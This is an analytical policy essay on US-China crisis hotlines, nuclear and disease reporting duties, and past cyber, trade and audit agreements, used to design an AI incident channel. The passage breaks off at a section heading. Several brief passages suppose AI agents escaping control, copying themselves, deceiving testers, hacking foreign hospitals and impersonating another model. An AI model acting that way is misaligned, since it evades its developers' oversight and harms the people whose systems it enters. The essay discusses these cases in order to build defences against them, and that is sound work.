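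In February 2023 American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China's defense ministry refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, saying Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to RSIS (2023), a Singaporean institute. Five days after the shootdown, Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the difficulty of reaching Beijing was "really dangerous", according to Fortune (2023).

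Beijing may not have broken any promise by refusing. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), which both governments accepted, sets the rules for the defense line. A government should normally request a call 48 hours in advance, though it may ask without notice in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively". The mechanism is voluntary, so a prompt written refusal complies with it.

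### Beijing's case against crisis lines

Many Chinese officials and scholars think a crisis line benefits the side that takes more risks near the other's coast. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol close to China, while Chinese forces rarely patrol close to the United States. If a phone call can contain the damage after a collision, Washington has less reason to keep its distance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who writes that Chinese leaders fear a working hotline could "embolden perceived American military provocations". Freeman and McFarland compare this view to objecting to seat belts for speeding drivers.

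Simple arithmetic shows where the argument is weak. The expected number of escalations in a year is N × q × e, where N is the number of American patrols, q is the chance that a patrol leads to an incident, and e is the chance that an incident escalates. A line that halved e would reduce the danger unless it also led Washington to at least double the expected number of incidents, by flying more patrols or flying them more recklessly. But Beijing objects to the patrols themselves, so it could still consider itself worse off with more patrols, even if each were less dangerous.

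China also cuts contact as a protest. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that Beijing refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", and she thinks this helps prevent accidental escalation. In an Associated Press report carried by Setopati, Ratner accused Beijing of closing channels to show displeasure and reopening them to show pleasure. Chinese officials think the main problem is Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests". Two scholars at the Chinese military's National Defense University argue that crisis measures cannot settle such differences.

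China's military weakness is also a factor. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could be open with each other because their forces were balanced, while China has been the weaker side. Yet Hu supports a new line between American and Chinese theater commanders, so not all Chinese experts reject hotlines.

The American reply is that a line is most useful when relations are worst. Mainprize argues in *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* that the ambiguity Chinese leaders seek in a crisis could itself lead to a military or even nuclear confrontation. Beijing can protest by canceling visits or expelling diplomats without closing the line it would use to explain an accident. Moscow, for example, stopped sending most of its nuclear data but kept its line open.

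An AI agent spreading through hospital computers would give the two governments much less time than they had in the EP-3 and balloon incidents. Beijing can argue that its silence has not started a war, since the EP-3 crew went home and the balloon dispute faded. But in both cases the governments had days to settle the matter, and neither faced continuing damage.

The patrol argument also applies less well to AI accidents. A government can order more spy flights when they become safer, but Washington gains nothing when an American company's AI agent hacks a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials could still suspect that an easy way to apologize would make American developers more careless, but any effect would probably be small because companies would still face lawsuits and lost business.

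### Who may answer

Even when Beijing wants to talk, its decision-making system makes a quick reply difficult. An American officer can often speak to a foreign counterpart on delegated authority. A Chinese officer usually needs explicit approval from the political leadership, and talking to foreigners without it risks accusations of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland write that the top leadership first agrees on a position with the relevant parts of the party and state, which can take days or longer.

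Bad news is also slow to reach China's leaders. Michael Green, a former US official, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that nobody in the Chinese system wants to "take bad news up to the top". He recalled that an agreement from the late 1990s, which was supposed to let the American commander in the Pacific reach his Chinese counterpart quickly, "didn't work".

The defense line is also slow to use, because the two sides must first give notice, agree to talk and set a time. Their defense ministers have unequal authority. Dong Jun, China's defense minister when the Jamestown Foundation published its analysis in 2024, could promise very little because he did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

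Despite these obstacles, Chinese leaders have delegated authority when they wanted to. On the disputed border with India, at least six hotlines connect battalion and brigade commanders, who can call each other without the 48-hour procedure. China also exchanges military data with Russia and its Central Asian neighbors under agreements from 1996 and 1997. The Jamestown Foundation therefore sees Beijing's silence as deliberate and believes China answers calls only when it fears escalation.

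The 2020 call fits the theory that Beijing answers when it considers a situation dangerous enough. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) reports that Chinese commanders feared an American attack before the presidential election, and that Milley reassured his counterpart, "It's not going to be a surprise." Unofficial contacts had helped by passing Chinese fears to the Pentagon first. The Pelosi visit fits less well, because American officials could not get through even though some of them compared it to watching two trains on a collision path. There are too few cases to predict from this theory which AI incidents Beijing would consider dangerous enough to answer.

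### How little research can show

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, called the Moscow hotline "invaluable in major crises". Ruhl's review for Founders Pledge found little evidence to test such claims. Governments have never published a full list of when they used the link, and they choose which messages to declassify. The 1967 war is an exception, and Ruhl classified 85.7 percent of its hotline messages as crisis management, 4.8 percent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 percent as mixed or unclear. These shares describe the senders' aims and don't measure whether the messages achieved them.

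The larger difficulty in judging whether hotlines work is that nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without one. Governments whose relations are improving may set up a line and also settle their disputes peacefully, even if the line contributes nothing. Individual cases do not help much either. The Soviet Union apparently used the hotline in December 1984 to explain that a stray missile heading toward Hamburg was a mistake, but little evidence about the episode survives. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline. Ruhl suggests testing the effect with war games in which only some teams can communicate, though players may not behave as presidents would.

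He still makes a case for hotlines, based on what a nuclear war would cost. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, and a 20 percent chance that such a war grows from one that kills a million people into one that kills a billion. If a more resilient hotline cut the 20 percent to 19.98 percent, it would save on average

0.01 × 0.0002 × 999 million ≈ 2,000 lives a year.

The estimate uses illustrative inputs and assumes that the line reduces the danger at all, which Ruhl admits is uncertain. If the line instead increased the chance of escalation by the same tiny amount, the same calculation would give 2,000 lives lost. The estimate is a reason to study hotlines and to build cheap ones, but it is not evidence that they work.

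### What the two records imply for an AI line

The four tests give different results for Moscow's centers and Beijing's lines.

| Test | Centers with Moscow | Lines with Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the promise precise? | Yes, for notices that a treaty requires | It sets hours for a reply, but a refusal counts as one |
| Can a breach be seen in time? | A dead line shows up within about two hours | An unanswered call is obvious at once |
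| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Yes for launch notices, no for the data Moscow withheld | Not in Beijing's view, since refusal is a useful protest |
| Does the arrangement survive a crisis? | The line does, though most of the traffic stopped | Usually not |

The closest precedent for an AI accident is the mistaken US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The US president called to explain, but China would not talk for days. An AI alert should therefore be useful even if nobody replies, which is another reason for it to begin with the network addresses to block. Freeman and McFarland cite Ruhl's suggestion that a text line could let the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying.

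Ruhl thinks the two governments could either build a dedicated AI line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. If they used the existing defense line, its 48-hour procedure would still apply, and that line has been a target for protest. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* favors a dedicated channel because the present ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Chinese leaders would still need to approve the new line's message forms in advance, as American and Russian leaders did in the 1980s, or its staff would face the same wait for permission.

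Routine traffic would be harder to create. Ruhl suggests exchanging notices of major AI training runs and new military AI systems. These notices would keep the desks in regular use, but each government would have to give a rival information it now guards. Frequent tests and drills would reveal almost nothing, but they would not show that the person at the other desk had authority to discuss a real case.

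Putting the desk in a civilian ministry would not protect it from suspension, because Beijing suspended climate talks along with military ones in 2022. The two sides could explicitly agree to keep the AI desk running whenever they suspend other contacts. Beijing could still break that promise, but it would have to stop answering the daily tests, which would be more conspicuous than declining one call. Washington should also have another way to reach Beijing ready. China has often used third parties to carry messages in a crisis, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Improving Nuclear Hotlines* (2024).

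An unanswered question, like a missing alert, would be weak evidence of an attack. Beijing has refused calls even when it was the injured party, as it did after the US bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

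## Duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments can choose whether to use a crisis line, but some international agreements make reporting mandatory. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report their own radioactive releases, and the International Health Regulations of 2005 require them to report disease outbreaks within their borders. The United States and China accepted both duties, though COVID-19 severely tested the health regulations.

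### The silence after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell neighboring countries or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away, and staff first looked for a leak at their own plant. The mix of radioactive substances and the wind direction suggested that they came from a damaged reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials initially told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced it in a short statement at 9 p.m. that day, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

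Until then, other governments had no reason to warn farmers to keep cattle indoors or parents to avoid fresh milk. Five months later, on 26 September 1986, the IAEA's member states adopted the notification convention, which came into force within weeks. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a summary by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, lists 136 parties, including four international organizations.

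### What a nuclear notice must contain

Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state has to send a notice when three conditions hold:

- An accident involves one of the listed facilities or activities, which range from any nuclear reactor to the transport of medical isotopes. Private companies under the state's jurisdiction count as well.
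- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

Chernobyl plainly met all three conditions. Smaller accidents are harder to judge because the last condition sets no numerical threshold, and the first to apply it is the state with the most to hide. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that reactors produce. Scientists later concluded that it most likely came from Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. Russia, a party to the convention, denied that there had been an accident. The amounts over most of Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the event did not meet the last condition.

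The state must send its first notice "forthwith", with no set number of hours, and give the accident's nature, time and place. It must then promptly provide more details, including what escaped and how much, the weather, monitoring results, and how the release will probably develop. The state has to report only what it knows at the time, and can give an "assumed" cause. The convention limits the details to facts that help other countries protect themselves, and the state can mark them as confidential. The sample AI alert for the hospital case follows the same principle.

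The IAEA passes the notice to its members and other states at risk, and keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available around the clock. The convention does not let the IAEA investigate an accident or declare a state in breach. But if a country without nuclear activities has a neighbor with a nuclear program that has not joined the convention, the IAEA must help it set up radiation monitoring on request. The drafters evidently expected some governments to stay outside the system and wanted their neighbors to have another source of warning.

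### Military accidents and missing penalties

The convention's list of accidents that states must report does not include those involving nuclear weapons. A separate clause says that states "may" report other accidents, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily. In a November note to the IAEA, China (1986) affirmed that it would report accidents that might have radiological effects across borders.

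India called the omission of weapons a serious defect but ratified anyway because of these "solemn assurances", according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which lists the parties and their declarations. Governments negotiating a duty to report AI accidents could make the same compromise, with a binding rule for companies and a voluntary pledge for armed forces. But the accidents a rival would fear most would then fall under the voluntary pledge, so a government could withhold notice of them without breaking any binding obligation.

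The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. If two states cannot settle a dispute within a year, either may take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of this when it joins. The Soviet Union opted out in 1986, China in 1987 and the United States in 1988. Neither China nor the United States can therefore use the treaty to take the other to court over a missed notice.

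### How the health rules decide what counts

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, rewrote its regulations in 2005, after an epidemic of the respiratory disease SARS. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) require a state to assess an unusual outbreak on its territory and, if it might become an international emergency, report it within 24 hours of that assessment. Each state also needs an office that the WHO can reach at any time.

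Four questions help a state decide whether to report:

1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must report an event if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. It must always report SARS, smallpox, polio and new types of influenza, because the rules automatically treat them as potential emergencies. The fourth question makes the duty more likely to apply when a report would be expensive, which is also when a government is most tempted to answer no to the other three.

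The 24-hour deadline starts only when the state finishes its assessment. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, so a report could come three days after local officials have passed the news to the capital. The first two of those days depend on when officials decide that the event is urgent. The United States, India and New Zealand proposed amendments that would write the 48-hour limit into the notification article, counting from when the national office receives the information (WHO, 2023). A text from the Council of the EU that appears to include the amendments adopted in 2024 still counts the 24 hours from the assessment.

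The WHO can use unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the state concerned to confirm them, a power the IAEA lacks under the nuclear convention. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide the public health information it has. Other countries must tell the WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, if they find imported cases. If a state turns down the WHO's offer to help assess an outbreak, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk is great enough.

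In return, the WHO generally keeps a state's own report from other governments until certain conditions are met, such as confirmation that the disease has spread abroad. This protects a government that reports a false alarm but delays the warning to other countries.

### The first weeks in Wuhan

The dates below come from the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of an international review of the pandemic response.

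| Date | In China | At the WHO and abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors send a sample from a patient with unexplained pneumonia to a private laboratory | |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices | |
| 31 December | A business news site reports one of the notices, and the commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases | The WHO learns of the outbreak by three routes |
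| 2 January 2020 | A Wuhan laboratory sequences almost the whole genome of the virus | |
| 3 January | Chinese officials brief the WHO on 44 cases | The WHO formally asks China to verify the reports |
| 5 January | | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The genome becomes public, from a sample sequenced in Shanghai | |
| 13 January | | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus passes between people | A WHO team arrives in Wuhan |
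| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | |
| 30 January | | The WHO declares an international emergency |

The WHO heard about the outbreak within about a day of the notices to hospitals. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed the WHO after seeing media reports, a system that scans public sources flagged a translated news story, and the WHO's China office noticed the Wuhan bulletin. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government under the reporting rule. The WHO's right to use unofficial reports therefore mattered more in the first days than China's duty to send official ones.

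When the WHO asked for verification, Chinese officials briefed it the same day. It is less clear whether China had already missed the 24-hour deadline for notification. "Pneumonia of unknown origin" was clearly unusual, and doctors had seen patients who did not respond to treatment, so China could probably have answered yes to two of the four questions by 30 December. But the rules leave that judgment to the state, and the Panel did not set out to assign blame.

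The more damaging delay was in confirming human-to-human transmission, which outsiders could not learn about from the news. The Independent Panel thinks there were signs of it by the end of December, but official confirmation came only on 20 January. If infections doubled about every six days, a plausible rate for the early outbreak, they would have grown roughly tenfold in those three weeks. Establishing how the virus spread took information from inside Wuhan's hospitals. The Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) found that details of the cases did not come quickly enough and called some of the information-sharing requirements "too vague". On 3 January, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the cases, which gave other doctors a reason to stay quiet.

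The Panel concluded that the health rules hindered rapid action more than they helped it. It thought the WHO could have told governments in early January to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. A similar presumption would suit AI alerts. Both governments would assume, until the developer proved otherwise, that an escaped agent had left copies running.

Faster notice would not have been enough. Thailand activated its emergency center by 4 January and Singapore set up a task force on 22 January, each before confirming a case. Most countries did little until March, even though the WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". A duty to report can give another government time to act, but whether that government uses the time depends on how prepared it is and how seriously it takes the sender.

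### The United States and the WHO after COVID-19

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026. The US health department accused the organization of praising China's response "despite evidence of early underreporting", according to Goodman's *Trump administration completes US’ split from the World Health Organization* (2026). The WHO replied that it had asked China for information after the first reports and had alerted the world by 11 January 2020, as The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026) reported. So the most severe punishment after the failures in Wuhan fell on the WHO, while China faced no penalty under the rules.

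The United States has also rejected the 2024 amendments, which added a new category of "pandemic emergency", according to New India Abroad (2025). The US health department's press release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claims that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns. The WHO denies that it has ever imposed any. The department also warned that unless the United States rejected the amendments in time, they would bind it even after it left the WHO, which suggests that the 2005 rules may still bind it.

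The US withdrawal from the WHO is legally disputed. Congress made paying outstanding dues a condition of leaving, and the United States still owed about $260 million. Early in 2026 the treaty's official record still listed the country as a party, according to Just Security, an American legal journal. Goodman quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin, who thinks the WHO has no power to make Washington pay.

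American officials say they will work directly with other countries on disease surveillance and have no plans to rejoin the WHO or attend as observers, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. They admit they have not yet worked out how to replace lost access to other countries' early-warning data, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. The AI incident channel fits this preference for bilateral deals, but it has no third party to collect reports from outsiders and ask the government concerned about them. The WHO did that for COVID-19 partly because of an email from Taiwan that Beijing might well have ignored.

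### China's missile notice of September 2024

On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than 40 years. Beijing said it had informed the countries concerned in advance. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some notice, which it welcomed. Japan said it had received only a maritime warning about falling space debris.

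No agreement with Washington obliged China to send this notice. The United States and Russia, by contrast, must give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area under their 1988 launch agreement. Both kinds of notice give away only the timing and location, because American satellites can detect the heat of a large missile within moments of launch. China probably wanted the test to be seen anyway.

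The test shows that Beijing can warn Washington about a dangerous event when it wants to. But China's leaders could approve this warning long before the launch, and they could not approve notice of an AI accident in advance. The slow approvals that have delayed Chinese replies in past crises would therefore matter much more.

### Why governments hide accidents

Governments sometimes hold back reports because they fear blame. The Chernobyl accident exposed faults in a Soviet reactor design as well as mistakes by the plant's operators. Governments also fear losing trade and travel. In May 1986, after Chernobyl, the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from much of Eastern Europe. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day. The South African government complained that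 other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting new variants. Governments may also want to protect secrets, especially where an accident involves military technology or a commercial lead.

A rough calculation shows what can outweigh these motives. Let B be the cost to a government if an accident becomes public, and C the extra cost if others discover that it hid the accident. Let H be the value of any help it gets by reporting, and q the chance that outsiders find out on their own. Reporting costs B − H, and hiding costs q(B + C) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

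q > (B − H) / (B + C).

Suppose a government loses 10 if an accident becomes known, and 5 more if it is caught hiding it. Without help, it should report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 67 percent. Help worth 4 for governments that report lowers that threshold to 40 percent. If other countries also promise not to punish a government that reports, and this cuts its loss before help from 10 to 6, the threshold falls to about 13 percent.

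These numbers are invented, and the formula treats the government as one person. A local official who could lose his job over an accident may hide it from the capital, even if the country would be better off reporting it. The formula also ignores the extra harm an accident does while it stays hidden. Still, it explains why missile notices are easy to get, since the chance of discovery is close to 100 percent. After Chernobyl, radiation monitors made discovery likely, but Moscow still delayed reporting the accident, perhaps because it underestimated the monitors or hoped to gain time.

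### Replacing the radiation monitor

No instrument outside an AI company records dangerous events inside it, so other countries would not detect a model deceiving its testers or copying itself within the company's network. The use of computing power leaves more traces, but a record of how many chips a company used would not show what its model did. An agent that reaches foreign computers leaves evidence in its victims' logs, but that evidence is easier to misread than a radioactive cloud. The Tencent agents, for instance, claimed to be Anthropic's Claude.

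If outsiders would discover only one hidden AI accident in ten, then with the values above, a government would report only if help and leniency cut the net burden of reporting from 10 to less than 1.5. This condition is hard to meet and suggests three ways to improve a duty to report AI accidents.

The simplest option is to make discovery more likely. Protecting employees who report accidents would help, as would independent researchers like those who found the Tencent agents. The two governments could also copy the health rules' verification clause. Either could send the other a report from an outside source, and the recipient would have 24 hours to supply the information it had. This would fill the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, since neither government has promised to answer the other's questions.

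Under a companion convention on nuclear emergencies, states can ask each other and the IAEA for assistance. A record in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1993) lists the United States and China as parties to that companion convention. An AI incident could also require the other country's help. An American company that loses control of an AI agent cannot shut down copies on Chinese servers, but Beijing can order the server owners to do it. The prospect of such help gives Washington a practical reason to send an alert quickly, but no reason to report an accident that stays inside a laboratory, because the other side has nothing useful to offer.

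Leniency for the side that reports is the hardest to arrange. American aviation authorities generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, which encourages them to admit mistakes. Washington and Beijing could similarly promise not to use an AI alert as grounds for sanctions or new export controls. Neither could easily verify that the other had kept this promise, because a government can always give another reason for a new restriction. The trade officials who run the AI talks would also be tempted to use any admission in their negotiations.

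Questions like those in the health rules could make the sample AI trigger easier to apply. An official could ask whether the system entered a foreign computer without permission, whether its developer can no longer shut it down, whether it has disrupted an essential service, and whether the other government might mistake the incident for an attack. Two yes answers would require an alert. An AI agent that got into a Chinese equivalent of Australia's Medicare portal would meet that threshold, for unauthorized entry and a possible misunderstanding, even though nobody was hurt. Some events, such as any intrusion into nuclear command systems, could require an alert automatically. The Wuhan outbreak is another reason to count the reporting deadline from when the company discovers the incident, as the sample trigger does.

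### Results on the four tests

The duty to give notice of launches is the most precise of these duties. The nuclear convention clearly covers a disaster like Chernobyl, but it sets no numerical threshold or deadline in hours. The health rules set deadlines, but a government can delay when they start to run.

Outsiders can detect a missile launch almost immediately, but they took about two days to detect the Chernobyl accident. They learned of the Wuhan outbreak within a day of the local alert but waited three weeks for confirmation that the disease was contagious. After an AI intrusion, they would be waiting to learn whether anyone had ordered it.

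None of the three duties carries an automatic penalty, and launch notices work without one. The duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks rely on the risk that a government will be caught and its reputation will suffer, but that risk did not produce full openness from Moscow in 1986 or from Wuhan in 2020. A duty to report AI incidents would rely on that risk even more, although concealment would be less likely to be discovered.

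The nuclear convention has lasted through hostility between its members. Russia and Ukraine are both still parties despite years of war, according to Treaty Database. The health rules also remained in force through the pandemic, but the United States, which had paid for about 18 percent of the WHO's budget, then left the organization, partly because it believed that China had hidden what it knew about the outbreak.

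## US-China agreements on cyber theft, audits and purchases

Duties to report accidents are hard to judge, because nobody knows how many accidents governments have hidden. Three agreements between Washington and Beijing left better evidence, and only the one on audits has clearly worked. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets, and a security firm counted Chinese break-ins before and after. In January 2020 China promised to buy fixed amounts of American goods and services, and trade statistics recorded what it bought. In August 2022 China agreed to let American inspectors examine Chinese audit firms, and the inspectors reported how much access they got.

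### The hacking pledge and the threat behind it

Obama and Xi announced the pledge on 25 September 2015, during Xi's first state visit to the United States. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage.

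The promise still allows a government to steal the plans of a fighter jet for its own air force, and to tolerate hackers whom it does not knowingly support. An accuser therefore has to establish who was behind an intrusion and what the stolen files were for, and the purpose can be impossible to establish from outside. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security firm FireEye, gives the example of navigation technology, which could serve military and commercial ends equally well.

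The two governments also made promises that so far have no equivalent in the AI incident channel. Each would give timely answers to the other's requests for information about malicious hacking, and would cooperate when asked to investigate attacks coming from its territory. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review the answers, and would have a hotline for problems that arose in handling the requests. This dialogue met three times by the end of 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced it with a new one that seems to have met only once. Chinese officials' more recent complaints about missing requests and missing replies suggest that neither side still follows the procedure.

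For more than a year before the pledge, the United States had been signalling to China that refusing would have consequences. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first such case against officials of a foreign state. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks, and by late August newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". He repeated the threat on the day of the pledge (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

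### What the count of break-ins shows

FireEye looked at 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014. The monthly figures add up to more than the total because FireEye's chart counts every intrusion active in a given month, so a long one appears several times. In the nine months after the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, compared with the 60 to 70 groups it had tracked in 2013.

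The fall in these figures began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, though some people took it as proof that the pledge worked. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a fall of 90 percent in two years and quoted American security executives and government advisers who thought Beijing was keeping its word. The figures dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. The firm described the agreement as one point in a longer series of changes, and Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, denied that the report was evidence that the deal was working.

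FireEye offered three causes for the decline: Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The timing fits the last two better. The largest military reform, which brought cyber units together under one command, came on 31 December 2015, a year and a half after the decline started. But Xi's campaign against officers who used state resources for private ends was already under way and could have stopped some hacking for profit. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, pointed to the indictments of May 2014, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. If he is right, the threat of punishment changed Chinese conduct, and the pledge mostly formalized that change.

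FireEye could count only the intrusions that its customers and its own tools detected, so a drop in the count could mean that hackers had stopped or that they were hiding better. Intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had fallen, which supports the finding because they have other ways of watching.

In 2018 American officials concluded that the theft had resumed. That November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and the US Trade Representative's office reported that Chinese hacking for commercial gain was continuing. In December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with breaking into firms that run other companies' computer systems, and through them into the clients' systems. Beijing denied the accusation, but several allied governments publicly supported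 it. No court has tried the two men. According to the charges, the campaign had been running since about 2014, so this group may never have stopped.

The threat had also become much weaker by then. The United States began a trade investigation of China in August 2017 and started imposing tariffs in July 2018, partly over hacking. A government already being punished for hacking has less reason to refrain from it. Some of the renewed hacking probably came before the tariffs, so the tariffs cannot be the whole explanation.

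### Purchase targets without a penalty

The US and China signed the Phase One trade deal on 15 January 2020. Its central promise, specified to the nearest hundred million dollars, was that China would buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 combined than it would have at the 2017 rate. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases month by month.

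| Category | Promised increase over two years | Share of the total target that China bought |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59% |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37% |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52% |
| Farm products | $32.0 billion | 83% |
| All categories | $200.0 billion | 57% |

The total target, including the 2017 level, was about $502 billion over two years, and China bought about $289 billion. Its purchases averaged $144 billion a year, less than the $151 billion it bought in 2017, so Bown concluded that China had made none of the additional purchases it promised.

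Some of the shortfall was not deliberate. The pandemic kept Chinese tourists and students at home, Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX, and oil prices were low in 2020. The targets were also probably out of reach from the start, especially for energy, where China would have had to buy several times as much as before. But farm sales came closest to their target, and state-owned companies buy much of China's grain and soybeans, so Beijing could do more when it directly controlled the buyers.

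The deal had a procedure for complaints but no judge to rule on them. A complaint would go from working-level officials to deputy ministers and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier. If they could not agree, the complaining side could suspend some of its own obligations or take another "proportionate" measure of its choosing. If the other side thought this was done in good faith, it could not retaliate. Otherwise, its only remedy was to leave the agreement.

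Washington did not use that permission to enforce the purchase targets. It already had tariffs on most Chinese goods, which the deal had barely reduced, and new ones would have raised prices for American importers. The deal also required the parties to consult if a natural disaster or another unforeseeable event delayed compliance, and China could have invoked that clause. Detecting the shortfall had taken weeks, but the Trade Representative's office opened a formal investigation into Chinese compliance only in October 2025, almost four years after the targets expired.

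China has kept its newer purchase promises somewhat better. After the truce of autumn 2025, the White House said that China would buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. China was on track to meet the soybean pledge for 2026 in November, but it had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), which the site's editors and software compiled from other news reports. Exports of rare earths, the metals that magnets and many electronic parts need, were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told reporters that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." That way, Beijing can stop delivering if Washington turns hostile. Installments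 suit purchases that can be made one shipload at a time, but they make it hard to know before the year ends whether a partner is breaking its promise or just slow.

### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The board works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for more than a decade China was one of the places where it could not carry out inspections. Chinese authorities cited laws on state secrets, according to DLA Piper (2022). They also insisted that Chinese agencies mainly conduct any on-site inspection, a requirement they dropped in April 2022, as IFLR's *PCAOB audit requirements for US-listed Chinese companies* reported.

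The requirement ended because of an American law, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020. The law covers companies whose auditors the PCAOB cannot fully inspect because a foreign government prevents it. If the PCAOB finds this three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, must ban trading in their shares. The PCAOB issued its first findings against mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021. They applied to every audit firm there, so a company could not avoid them by switching to a more cooperative local auditor. According to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, roughly 200 companies were at risk, with a combined market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

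Congress was also considering a bill to shorten the period to two years, which would have made the findings due at the end of 2022 decisive. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022) calls it the most detailed agreement the board had reached with China. Without consulting Chinese officials, the board would choose which firms, files and suspected violations to examine. It would see complete working papers, keep whatever it needed and question audit staff directly.

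Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* (2022) says that nobody may black out passages, even in papers that Chinese authorities consider sensitive. Inspectors can view a limited class of restricted data, such as personal details, but normally can't keep copies unless they need them to support a finding. The PCAOB may pass everything on to the SEC for use in court. The two sides did not publish the full text, so outsiders must rely on the American summaries.

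### Testing the promise before believing it

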